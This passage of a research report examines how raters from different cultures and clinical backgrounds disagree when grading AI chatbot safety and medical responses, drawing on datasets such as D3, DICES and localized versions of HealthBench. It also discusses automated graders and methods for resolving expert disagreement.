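| PRISM | Raters' own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 1.4% |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 1,039 | 0.4%* |

*Zone did not significantly improve the model.

The average is 5.1%, about the same as for age, gender and ethnicity together. It falls to 3.2% without the CulturalFrames dataset, where the figure may be high partly because each culture judged different images.

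Zone still improved the model in six of the eight datasets after the researchers accounted for demographics, but not the same six. It no longer helped in DIVE, whose raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom but were born in 50 different countries, and it now helped in CREHate.

Cultural zone explains roughly 1% of the total variance in grades in Saakyan and colleagues' model of D3. Differences in strictness between raters account for about 22% of the variance, and zone explains 5% of those differences. The two zones furthest apart, African-Islamic and Confucian, differ by 0.49 points, while two people picked at random from the same zone would typically differ in strictness by about 0.7 points.

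### How can a small average hide a large difference?

Suppose clinicians in two countries grade 1,000 AI responses on a five-point scale. They give the same grades to 950 of them. The other 50 concern families and suicide, and clinicians in one country grade them two points lower. The countries' averages differ by only 0.1 points, so a developer comparing averages could easily overlook the two-point gap on those 50 responses.

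Because the models estimate a single effect for each zone, differences in opposite directions can also cancel out and go undetected. All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries saw harm in a comment attacking the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries saw harm in a comment praising Uganda's fight against homosexuality, compared with one of five from secular, survival countries.

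The same thing happened with gender in D3. Women's grades were only 0.03 points higher than men's overall, but they were 0.26 points higher in the English-speaking zone and 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone.

Homan and colleagues give an example from within the United States. A user told a chatbot that they were going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% considered the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Yet across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference between racial groups when they analyzed race alone.

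A factor that explains little of the variance can still make a sizable difference if raters vary enough. In DICES, zone explained only 7.6% of the rater variance, but the odds that an Indian rater would call a conversation unsafe were 2.9 times those for an American. For a conversation that experts had labeled benign, the model's estimated chance of an unsafe rating is about 11% from a typical American rater and about 27% from a typical Indian rater. This difference is almost as large as the one the model estimates between benign and extremely harmful conversations. The estimate is rough because there were only 119 raters, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.4 to 5.8.

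### Would a panel miss a tenth of unsafe items?

Saakyan and colleagues also estimate that a panel that left out one culture could wrongly call roughly 10% of items safe. This estimate is based on a specific definition of a "culturally sensitive" item.

They first divide the map into four quadrants, such as traditional/survival and secular/self-expression. A quadrant counts for an item if at least three of its raters judged the item and those raters were not all of the same gender or age group (or, in some datasets, ethnicity). On most of the graded scales, they treat any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, even if the comment is only mildly offensive.

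The researchers then estimate *H*, the probability that most people in a quadrant would call the item unsafe. They start from the assumption that every possible rate of "unsafe" judgments is equally likely, and update it with the votes. The score for a quadrant combines these probabilities:

**S = H for this quadrant × (1 − H) for each of the other quadrants**

An item is culturally sensitive if *S* is above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant. This means it is more likely than not that this quadrant would call the item unsafe and all the others would call it safe.

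Suppose only two quadrants count, with three raters each. If two raters in the first quadrant and none in the second call an item unsafe, *H* is 0.69 for the first and 0.06 for the second. *S* is 0.69 × 0.94, or 0.64, so the item qualifies. If one rater in the second quadrant changes their vote to unsafe, *S* falls to 0.47 and the item no longer qualifies.

By this definition, 10.9% of items in D3, 13.1% in DICES and 13.9% in DIVE were culturally sensitive. The average share across six datasets falls from 10.5% when the cutoff for *S* is 0.5 to 3.4% at 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.9.

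Some items will qualify by chance. If everyone in both quadrants had the same 30% chance of calling an item unsafe, two groups of three raters would meet the definition about 17% of the time. Adding raters makes this less likely, except on items where both groups are close to evenly split. Shuffling the raters among the quadrants at random and repeating the calculation would show how much of the 10% is due to chance.

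Chance could also explain some of the most striking examples. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the D3 data, lists comments on which the eight regions split four against four. One was about transgender athletes. Most raters in the Arab region and North America found it offensive, while most in Western Europe and the Indian region did not. If people everywhere were evenly divided about a comment, eight regional majorities would split four against four about 27% of the time. There is better evidence that, across the dataset, regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion.

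In another way, the 10% may be too low. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that about 10% of *unsafe* items could be missed, but their figure is a share of all items, including those that everyone considers safe. In their counts for DICES, the Indian raters' quadrant judged 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe, and 107 of these were culturally sensitive, meaning that the Americans probably considered them safe. An all-American panel could have missed almost half of the conversations that Indian raters considered unsafe. An all-Indian panel could have missed 23 of the 127 (18%) that Americans considered unsafe.

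Calling an item "missed" also means treating it as unsafe if most people in any one quadrant object to it. That is a cautious rule for finding possible harm, but it would make a comment supporting gay rights unsafe if most people in one quadrant objected to it. Davani and colleagues explicitly avoid treating any culture's labels as more correct than another's.

### Can language models stand in for raters?

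Recruiting raters in every quadrant is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the ratings from each quadrant. They trained two fairly small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on human ratings, and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to imitate raters from the four quadrants.

The models did better on DICES and CREHate than a rule that calls everything unsafe. On D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants, they did not consistently beat that rule. The prompted models were small and ran at low effort, so stronger models might do better. But the prompt described the quadrants' values, not the people who live there, so a model could imitate a devout traditionalist perfectly and still be wrong about the raters who signed up in Egypt.

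The researchers are more hopeful about using models to pick out items that need raters from several cultures. They tested the two trained models on an even mix of culturally sensitive comments and comments that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma scored 0.72 on F1, which falls with both false alarms and missed items, while flagging everything would have scored 0.67. The gain is modest, and the task was easier than real screening, where only about one item in ten is culturally sensitive. Training on D3 also did not carry over to DICES or CREHate, so a developer with a new kind of task would probably have to collect human ratings from several cultures first.

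### Do these results apply to clinicians?

There is no simple way to convert the public's ratings into experts' ratings. In a second DICES set of 350 conversations, rated only by Americans, safety specialists and the majority of lay raters disagreed on 34% of them. In nearly all of these, the specialists considered the conversation unsafe and the public considered it safe. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) reports many disagreements in the other direction about AI images. Lay raters considered about a quarter of the images unsafe although most specialists had called them safe, and the two groups disagreed most about bias. The specialists in both studies were experts in content policy, not medicine.

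The tasks are seldom clinical either. Only about 7% of the 350 conversations were on medical topics, and most of the other datasets concern hate speech, offensive comments or images. A clinician's judgment of whether a response is safe may differ from their judgment of whether it is kind or distasteful.

Culture may also have less effect on how strict raters are in general when the raters are clinicians applying a rubric. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench.

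The zones are also crude. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the map ignores differences within countries and may encourage stereotypes of poorer countries. Values may not even explain the zones' effect. In PRISM, neither axis of the map predicted safety ratings (p = 0.65 and p = 0.74), although zone did (p = 0.003). Language, religious history or the conversations people chose to have could explain the zones' effect instead.

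### A study with clinicians

A direct test would have clinicians from several countries grade the same AI responses, but such studies are hard to find. *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* comes fairly close. It surveyed 52 physicians, including 25 in North America, 13 in Africa and 8 in Asia. Surgeons were the largest group, and more than half of the physicians had under five years of experience. Eight physicians are too few to represent all of Asia, and a surgeon may prefer a response that a psychiatrist would not consider safe.

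A better study could recruit 30 mental health clinicians in each of five countries, including India and the United Kingdom. If clinicians within a country typically differ in strictness by 0.6 points, the study could reliably detect a gap of about 0.4 points between two countries. With six clinicians per country, it could reliably detect only a gap of about one point or more. Recruiting this many clinicians is realistic, since Boberg and colleagues persuaded 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases.

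Every clinician would grade the same 60 responses. The researchers could write 15 messages from users in distress and give each one two replies, one that encourages the user to involve the family and one that protects the user's privacy. They would present each exchange twice, once with the user in London and once with the user in Chennai. If British clinicians prefer privacy only for the user in London, they are probably thinking of British law and services. If they prefer it for both users, they may hold a more general principle, or know too little about Chennai. Asking for a brief reason with each grade would help distinguish these explanations.

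The clinicians would grade 15 of the responses again a month later, to separate their settled views from occasion noise. Each clinician would give 75 grades in total, far fewer than the 360 each psychiatrist gave in the study by Jafari and colleagues. Bilingual clinicians could grade some responses in both languages to check whether the translation had changed them.

The analysis should compare countries on each type of response as well as on general strictness, and the researchers should publish the full spread of grades within each country. Members of the public in the same five countries could also grade the same responses. If their grades differed between countries in the same way as the clinicians' did, developers would have more reason to use D3 and DICES as a guide to where clinicians will disagree.

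## What happens when a rubric written for one health system is used in another?

A chatbot that tells a Japanese user with chest pain to call 119 gives the right number but gets no credit for it if the rubric lists Brazilian numbers. Hisada and colleagues, who adapted part of HealthBench for Japan, found that errors like this barely affect which model ranks first, although they change many of the underlying judgments. Naming the country in the criterion fixes most of these errors. Some disputes remain, and these also occur between doctors in the same country.

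### Adapting HealthBench for Japan

Hisada and colleagues started from a machine translation by GPT-5.5 and selected 80 conversations with patients or other laypeople. GPT-5.5 then searched Japanese sources, such as government agencies and medical societies, and drafted a Japanese version of every criterion, with citations. For each criterion, a physician chose the plain translation or the draft, or wrote a new version. Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing where each criterion came from, and the research team settled the remaining disputes.

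The first physicians accepted the draft for 81% of criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch. Both reviewers approved 93.6% without changes. The team dropped one conversation, which asked for a translation from English into French, leaving 79 consultations and 1,022 criteria. The physicians' fees were about 11,000 yen per consultation.

Reviewers found five draft criteria that still contained foreign assumptions. In each, the model had inserted a Japanese term without adapting the rest of the criterion. In one, it named a Japanese institution for a service that does not exist in Japan.

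To see what the adaptation changed, the researchers had 18 models answer every conversation three times, and an automated grader scored the responses with both the translated rubric and the adapted one. The average score rose only from 0.424 with the translated rubric to 0.451 with the adapted one. The two resulting rankings of the models had a Kendall's tau of 0.817, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Of the 153 pairs of models, 14 changed order.

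Verdicts on single criteria were much less stable. In 44 consultations the conversation was the same in both versions, so the grader could judge the same responses with both rubrics. When a criterion's wording had changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped between "met" and "not met". But automated graders are not fully consistent, and 7.3% of verdicts flipped even when the wording was identical. The new wording therefore accounts for roughly ten of the 17.7 percentage points.

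Not all of that has to do with Japan. The rate was 10.7% for criteria the model had only retranslated and 25.5% for those adapted to Japanese care. The team also fixed faults in the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for telling the user what to do while waiting for the ambulance, which is good advice in any country.

### How can a stable ranking hide errors?

The conversation about chest pain was originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and one criterion gives 9 points for telling the user to call Brazilian emergency numbers. With the translated rubric, none of the 54 responses from the 18 models earned these points. The adapted rubric gives the points for telling the user to call 119 instead, and 48 of the responses earned them. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number. One response by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 with the translated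 rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one.

Nearly every response lost the same 9 points because of this mistake, so it could hardly affect the ranking. A gain of 0.33 on one of 79 consultations also adds only about 0.004 to a model's overall score, while the best and worst models were almost 0.28 apart.

Scoring errors can also cancel out within one response. For example, a translated rubric might wrongly deny a response 5 points for recommending a Japanese medicine and wrongly give it 5 points for recommending an American screening schedule.

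A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the models are. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with both rubrics, but its lead over Weblab-MedLLM, a model trained on text derived from Japanese medical papers and guidelines, grew from 0.039 to 0.117. A hospital choosing between the two might reasonably ignore the first gap but not the second.

A developer who only wants to know roughly which model is best could therefore use the translation. It would be a poor choice for training, because each verdict affects what the model learns. The model would get 9 points for giving a Japanese user a Brazilian emergency number and none for giving 119, the correct one.

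### Fact, law, availability or values?

The emergency number is a fact that nobody in Brazil or Japan disputes, so a criterion that names the country solves the problem.

A translator who changes only the name of a drug can create a new error. Hisada and colleagues give the example of an Italian conversation about a cough syrup, where one criterion has a penalty related to the syrup's ingredients. Suppose a response loses points for saying that the syrup contains codeine, because the Italian product doesn't. If the translator substitutes a Japanese syrup that does contain codeine, the response loses points for a true statement. This is still an error of fact, but to correct it someone has to know what the penalty was for.

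Other changes concern which drugs doctors can get or normally use. For a patient on warfarin, the Japanese version replaces enoxaparin, a newer form of the blood thinner heparin, with the older form. A local guideline or list of approved drugs can settle which drug the rubric should name.

Blood pressure is less straightforward. American guidelines class a reading of 135/85 as stage 1 hypertension, while Japanese guidelines call it elevated and start hypertension at 140/90. If the criterion names Japan, the grader knows which label is correct, but not which country's threshold is better. A lower threshold identifies more people who might benefit from early treatment, but it also means many others are diagnosed with a disease. Two committees could read the same trials and weigh those effects differently.

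In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort HealthBench's conversations and rubrics by whether they suit Japan. In one conversation, a user with scalp psoriasis could not afford to return to the clinic. One criterion is whether the response distinguishes short unsupervised use of clobetasol, a very strong steroid, from longer supervised use. The researchers call such advice dangerous in Japan, where clobetasol requires a prescription.

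Clobetasol requires a prescription in the United States as well as in Japan, so this isn't simply a question of law. The physician who wrote the criterion may have pictured someone with a half-used bottle at home, for whom a few nights of treatment would be better than nothing. Another physician might never encourage this without an examination. They would disagree about how much risk to accept for a patient who can't pay for a visit, and they could both be American. Gemini judged the criterion unsuitable for Japan, and no Japanese physician checked that judgment.

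The same analysis reports that over 60% of HealthBench's criteria need changes for Japan. But the published counts add up to 5,000, which is the number of conversations in HealthBench, and it has far more criteria than that. Each label therefore probably covers a whole rubric, which needs changes if even one criterion does. If each of 11 criteria independently had an 8% chance of needing a change, 60% of rubrics would need changes. In JHealthBench-L, about a third of the criteria changed for reasons specific to Japan, but the researchers deliberately included many consultations that seemed to need changes.

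### Do Japanese doctors agree about a Japanese rubric?

Japanese physicians often disagreed even when applying a rubric adapted to Japan, and differences between countries can't explain much of that disagreement. During the review, two physicians independently judged whether a response to each consultation met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria for which both had judged the same wording (kappa 0.51).

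The original HealthBench physicians agreed only slightly less than the Japanese physicians did. HealthBench's public data include physicians' grades for 52 of the consultations, and their agreement was 0.728, compared with 0.756 for the Japanese physicians, on a version of F1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". The comparison is rough because the two groups graded different responses, but a local rubric and a panel from one country don't seem to have removed much of the disagreement.

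The study could reveal little about differences in values because of how the team adapted the rubrics. They instructed GPT-5.5 to preserve what each criterion tested and how many points it carried. The physicians could change the points but did so for only 14 criteria. Perhaps they shared the priorities reflected in HealthBench, or perhaps physicians with about half an hour per consultation tend to leave the existing numbers alone. The reasons they recorded most often for their changes were guidelines (19 consultations), drugs and devices (15) and care pathways (14).

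### India, Brazil and Africa

In India, Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. It answered 244 of 330 HealthBench questions. HealthBench's automated grader gave its responses low scores, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly. Two of the researchers then looked for the reasons:

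| User's question | Chatbot's response | HealthBench criterion | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I breastfeed in public? | No Indian law forbids it | Mentions that US law protects it | Law |
| What does an IUD cost? | Free in government hospitals | Gives costs with and without insurance, in dollars | Health system |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Lists low-mercury fish such as rohu and katla | Lists high-mercury fish to avoid | Partly availability |
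| My period is two weeks late. Is this normal? | Suggests a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" | Suggests a test "if sexually active" | Values |

Naming India in the criterion would solve the first two problems but only part of the third. An Indian rubric should list fish sold in India, but the chatbot didn't name any high-mercury fish to avoid, and a pregnant woman in Mumbai needs that warning too.

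Indian doctors could still disagree about the fourth even when India is named. Dey and colleagues prefer the vaguer wording because it does not presume that the user has had sex, and sex before marriage is taboo in India. Another Indian doctor might prefer the direct wording, because a woman who misses the hint could find out weeks later that she is pregnant.

In one case, local context doesn't seem to excuse the chatbot's response. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, cried every day and could not sleep well. The chatbot told her these feelings were normal and suggested turmeric milk, chamomile tea, meditation, talking to family or friends, and seeing a doctor if the feelings didn't go away. Under the HealthBench criterion, the response should give examples of prescription drugs such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues object that these drugs require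 a prescription in India, but they require one in the United States too. There may be good reasons not to name drugs to her, but the chatbot never asked whether she had thought of harming herself or her baby, which would be a serious omission in either country.

The two reviewers were co-authors of the study, and some of the other authors work for the foundation that developed the chatbot. An independent panel might have defended fewer of the chatbot's responses.

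Brazil's HealthBench-BR shares little with HealthBench except its name. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) built it from 178 official guidelines. It contains 1,780 statements that a model must label true or false. The results suggest that models can look up much of what is specific to a country. One small open model labeled 59.4% of the test statements correctly on its own and 90.0% when it could retrieve relevant text first. Retrieval would help a model much less in deciding how firmly to urge a frightened patient to see a doctor.

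Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, make a related proposal with Africa in mind. They worry that a rubric based on expert opinion will preserve regional biases and the habits of individual doctors. They propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline, with rules for when local context overrides the guideline. This would work well for blood pressure stages, but less well for questions that guidelines leave to the doctor.

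Local experts do not always want local standards. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical chatbots, local experts defined separate grading dimensions for a chatbot in Kenya and one in South Africa. The dimensions differed partly because one chatbot coached users on diabetes and lifestyle and the other dealt with ear problems. Some requirements were very specific, such as allowing for users whose canteen offers little choice of food. But for bleeding and reduced fetal movements in pregnancy, the Kenyan standard drew on guidance from the WHO and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence.

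A rubric can also define its setting too broadly. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), two Nigerian physicians rated how appropriate responses were for "African healthcare contexts". They could judge what would work in Nigeria, but drug supplies and laws differ across the continent.

### Automated graders in other languages

A well-adapted rubric can still give wrong scores if the automated grader misjudges responses in the local language. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, compared a grader with medical experts on 45 responses each in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Both scored five qualities, including safety, from 1 to 5:

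| Language | Experts' average | Grader's average | Scores within one point | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |

The concordance coefficient is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, and it falls if one of the graders is consistently stricter.

The very low Japanese figure could reflect generous experts rather than a grader that was bad at Japanese, since different experts graded each language. The Japanese experts' scores were also close to the maximum, which tends to lower concordance just as it lowers the ICC. To distinguish a poor grader from a generous expert, researchers need to know how well two experts agree on the same responses. Hisada and colleagues had that information for JHealthBench-L, where all nine grader setups were stricter than the physicians' final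 verdicts but agreed with them better than the two physicians agreed with each other. That comparison favors the graders somewhat, because the final verdicts had already resolved the physicians' differences.

HealMed did not check the grader against experts in Swahili or Zulu, where it gave its lowest scores. The grader scored 47% of Swahili and 60% of Zulu responses below 3, compared with 10% in English. Some of this decline is real, because the models' scores also fell by 15 percentage points in Swahili and 29 in Zulu on questions with fixed answers, which need no grader. But if the grader reads Zulu poorly, it may also have given good responses low scores.

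*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies in which automated graders agreed poorly with people in Marathi, Bengali, Punjabi and Odia. In one study, the grader's ranking still correlated with the human ranking (tau = 0.76), so a developer who checked only the rankings would probably have trusted the grader.

An apparent cultural error can also be a grader's mistake, or no mistake at all. In the 2025 analysis by Hisada and colleagues, GPT-4.1 advised a Japanese user with diabetes to eat foods such as tofu and natto. The response failed a criterion that lists tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt as examples of protein. Under HealthBench's instructions, a response need not include every example on such a list, so leaving out yogurt should not have mattered. But the criterion also required advice to eat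 more protein to feel full, and the grader found none, so the response may have deserved to fail for a reason unrelated to Japan.

### What naming the country settles

Some HealthBench rubrics include a criterion for giving an American or Russian hotline. If the young woman who wants to hide her suicidal thoughts from her family lived in Osaka, those hotlines would be useless to her. Naming Japan in the criterion would fix that, but it would not determine whether encouraging her to tell her family is worth 5 points, 10 or none.

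A developer can find out which kind of dispute it has by naming the country in the criterion and asking the same clinicians to grade the same responses again. If they now agree, they were probably picturing different countries before.

If they still disagree, rewording the criterion may help. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) instructs the model that writes its rubrics to check the reasoning, not the conclusion, whenever a claim is debatable. In the young woman's case, "encourages the user to tell a family member" might become "asks how her family would react before suggesting whom to tell". Many clinicians on both sides could accept that, but one who believes the family must know would still want the chatbot to do more than ask.

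## Which disagreements are mistakes, and which are reasonable differences?

Clinicians may grade the same AI response differently for at least six reasons, and only one of them, a slip such as skipping a line, is simply the rater's mistake. If a vague criterion leads them to use one word in two senses, whoever wrote the rubric is at fault. If they lack facts they need, the fault is in the test case. Clinicians who work under different laws can each be right where they work. When clinicians disagree about an unsettled empirical question, at least one of them is wrong, but nobody yet knows which. When they differ in values, more information may not settle the disagreement.

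### Six sources and their tests

All six can affect how clinicians grade the chatbot's response to the young woman who is hiding her suicidal thoughts from her family.

A tired clinician might miss the chatbot's last remark, "we can keep this between us for now", and mark "promises secrecy" as not met. Asking the same clinician to grade the response again a few weeks later would probably expose the slip. An easier check is to show raters their own grades and the reasons they gave. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a test of this on a language task. Annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. When they reviewed their own work, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) had no explanation that its author still accepted. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed these labels, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels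 that other annotators accepted too. But filtering by peer approval will almost certainly raise agreement, and it can remove a correct minority view as easily as a mistake.

The criterion "encourages the user to tell a family member" is vague. The chatbot suggested "maybe a cousin or a friend", and raters may not agree on whether a cousin counts. Rewriting the criterion, for example as "encourages the user to tell a parent", can show whether the wording caused the disagreement. If clinicians then agree that the response doesn't meet the criterion, they were only disagreeing about what "family member" meant. If they start to argue about whether the user ought to tell her parents, they also disagree about what good advice is, which the vague wording had hidden.

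Some facts about the young woman are missing. One clinician may picture loving parents and another a violent father. In HealthBench, missing information more than doubled the odds of a disagreement. Researchers can test whether it explains this one by adding a sentence about how her parents reacted the last time she asked for help. They can also let clinicians say that they don't know enough to grade the response, like the "cannot assess" verdict in the automated grading software that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe in *Autorubric*. If half the panel chose that option, the developer would know to add the missing facts before debating the grade.

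A British psychiatrist may be free to respect a patient's wish for secrecy, while a Chinese psychiatrist may need a guardian's consent to admit her to hospital. If the two agree once they know which country she lives in, their disagreement was about law or local services.

Clinicians may also disagree about how the user would react. One may expect that urging her to tell her family would get her help sooner, while another expects her to close the chat. Only outcome evidence can settle this. Researchers could compare two acceptable versions of the response among users who agree to be contacted later, and record how many told someone or saw a professional. Such a study would be slow and ethically difficult, and an average result could hide harm to users with dangerous families. In the meantime, researchers can find out whether clinicians' expectations differ by asking each to predict how 100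 such users would react.

Suppose two clinicians both predict that 40 of the 100 users would tell a relative and 20 would leave the chat. One thinks the benefit is worth the risk of users leaving, and the other thinks a chatbot should never push a user who has asked for privacy. They have the same facts and expectations but weigh them differently, so they differ in values or clinical framework. To test this, each clinician has to answer the other's reasons in a structured discussion. If they understand each other and their reasons are still opposed, more discussion is unlikely to help.

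Disputes often have more than one of these sources. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 12 American clinicians on criteria for how chatbots should talk to teenagers. The clinicians refined the criteria over 11 rounds of review, discussion and scoring, and two calibration sessions brought their ratings closer together. They still disagreed about whether a chatbot should ask about risks the teenager hasn't mentioned or avoid introducing new concerns. Part of this disagreement is empirical, and studies of human interviewers have generally found that asking about suicide doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. But a clinician can accept that finding and still object to asking about self-harm when a teenager came to talk about an exam.

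### How much does the wording of a criterion matter?

Vague criteria don't seem to cause most of the disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the wording of the criteria as factual, procedural or value-laden. The odds of a dispute were about 22% higher for criteria whose share of value-laden wording was one standard deviation above average. Across the 34 criteria, the researchers' measures of wording and length explained 19% of the differences in how often physicians disagreed. But the criterion accounted for only about 4–7% of the total variation in disagreement, so even perfect wording could not have removed much of it. Most of the variation was between cases judged by the same criterion.

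This result is less discouraging because the measure is crude. The three models classified between 71% and 91% of the wording as value-laden. The result also comes from comparing different criteria, whereas rewriting a single criterion seems to have helped Reese and colleagues' raters agree.

How often raters disagree also depends on the kind of judgment a criterion requires, even when the raters are language models with no nationality or clinical training. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade the same research reports against 931 criteria. The models disagreed on 27.9% of judgments that called for critical analysis, but on 14–15% of those that asked for a list or for depth. The researchers sorted the criteria by keywords, so the categories are rough. Still, a developer who sees experts split over "responds with appropriate sensitivity" shouldn't assume that their cultures or clinical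 frameworks are responsible.

### What happens when experts discuss disputed cases?

The most detailed evidence comes from sleep medicine. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues had 36 experts, most of them certified sleep technologists, label 30-second stretches of overnight recordings as waking or one of four stages of sleep. A panel of three labeled each of the 12 patients' recordings, and members of the same panel disagreed about 4,543 of the 10,349 stretches (44%).

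The experts then took turns reviewing the disputes online under pseudonyms. They could read the reasons the others had given, and had to cite a rule from the official guidelines to relabel a stretch. After each expert had taken one turn, the whole panel agreed on 84% of stretches, up from 56%, and 37% of the disputes were still unresolved.

The odds that a dispute would stay unresolved were about 1.6 times as high when the experts on a panel came from different places, and 1.8 times as high when they had different amounts of experience. This is weak evidence about culture, because all but three of the experts were in the United States or Canada. Each panel also saw a different patient, so a mixed panel's unresolved disputes could be due to an unusually difficult patient rather than the mix of experts.

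The specific feature in dispute mattered far more than anyone's background. The odds of a lasting dispute were about 170 times as high when only some of the panel cited slow brain waves, a sign of deep sleep. Part of this is automatic, since experts who defend different labels will cite different features. But identifying slow waves is not a matter of values, and two technologists can read each other's reasons, look at the same trace and still see different things in it. A dispute can therefore survive discussion without being about values, so researchers have to look at the experts' reasons as well.

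In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied online workers with no special expertise. Small groups discussed whether a product review was sarcastic, or whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place. At the end, each worker could choose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". Groups were less likely to settle a dispute if their members attributed it to personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. On sentences with a known answer, workers became more accurate after a discussion, but not after only seeing how the others had voted. The comparison groups had only about 25 workers each, but the result suggests that people learn more from each other's reasons than from each other's votes.

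### Does discussion produce conformity?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have helped their three psychiatrists. They argue that long discussion could make the ratings a measure of group conformity, and that reaching agreement would require someone to abandon a clinical philosophy. They also point out that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer. These worries are reasonable, but the psychiatrists never discussed their disputed grades after rating the responses, so the study could not test whether discussion would have resolved any of their disagreements.

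There is some evidence of social pressure. When three sleep technologists met in person before the main study, the discussion sometimes favored the most dominant person or the one who seemed most expert, so the researchers later hid everyone's identity.

The study of online workers is less reassuring about groupthink than it seems. In 136 groups that began split two to one, the original majority prevailed about half the time, and the researchers concluded that their method discouraged groupthink. But they counted unresolved disputes together with minority wins. If the majority had won 48% of the disputes and the minority 16%, with 36% unresolved, the test would have given much the same result, even though the majority would have won three times as often as the minority.

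Some researchers avoid the risk by leaving disagreements alone. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) reports that three psychiatrists independently rated the suicide risk in 20 posts on a four-level scale. Each pair differed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level, so they had little to gain from a discussion. Leaving disagreements alone would work less well in the young woman's case, because a clinician who missed the promise of secrecy would go uncorrected.

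On balance, discussion is worth having as long as nobody is required to agree. Raters should first check their own grades in private, which catches slips without social pressure. They can then exchange written reasons anonymously and are free to keep disagreeing, while the researchers keep the original grades. A few weeks later, each rater should grade new responses alone. Raters who were persuaded will apply their new view to similar cases, while those who only gave in will probably return to their old one.

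A record of why raters disagreed is useful even if they continue to disagree. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) found that eye care workers who saw experts' discussions understood the reasons for a diagnosis better than workers who only learned which of their labels were wrong. The study had only ten participants, but clinicians who grade AI responses could benefit in a similar way from reading why an earlier panel disagreed.

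### Why a steady pattern doesn't prove a reasoned position

A clinician can give the same unusual grade again and again because of a misunderstanding rather than a considered view. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, asked two trainee clinical psychologists which safety checks applied to messages in chatbot conversations. On the 19 messages in a pilot, they disagreed four times about crisis resources. These disagreements followed a pattern, which repeating the ratings would only have confirmed. The pattern came from two questions about definitions, which the team later settled in writing.

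A clinician could also grade consistently out of habit, or because they misread which end of the scale was high. Even psychiatrist C, who gave nearly every response a 2 for boundaries and disclaimers, explained the rule behind those grades only after the grading.

A better test is to ask raters for their reasons first, then use those reasons to predict how their grades will change. If C was looking for a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, adding "I'm an AI, not a professional" to a response should raise the grade, and adding a warmer sentence shouldn't. If a clinician protects the young woman's privacy because families can react badly, the grade should change if we add to the case that her parents have been kind and helpful before. If the grade stays the same, the clinician's stated reason doesn't explain it, though a principle such as respect for an adult's wishes still might.

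### Why consensus doesn't prove correctness

Agreement can be just as misleading. The New York doctors diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than later reviewers of the same records did. These doctors shared a broad idea of the illness, so a second opinion from a colleague would often have repeated the first diagnosis.

Discussion can also lead a group to the wrong answer. Among the online workers studied by Schaekermann and colleagues, groups whose members thought the case needed more expertise were more likely to agree on an incorrect label. In the sleep study, the experts trusted the final labels more than their original ones, but there was no independent record of the patients' true sleep stages. The discussions changed the share of sleep labeled as REM (rapid eye movement) sleep by between −7.5% and +1.4%, which matters because doctors use that share in assessing some brain diseases.

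Sometimes the final label shows only whose judgment was given priority. Lyu and colleagues had 94 messages that both trainees had rated. The trainees agreed on 41, and for 52 of the other 53 the researchers used the more experienced trainee's label, following a rule they had set in advance. This rule is quick and transparent, but the more experienced rater can still be wrong. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with the other trainee's labels. Their conclusions pointed in the same direction, although one figure moved by 9.8 percentage points. Any developer who has to choose one label could run the same check.

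### A study that separates the sources

The five-country study outlined earlier could separate most of these sources with a few changes:

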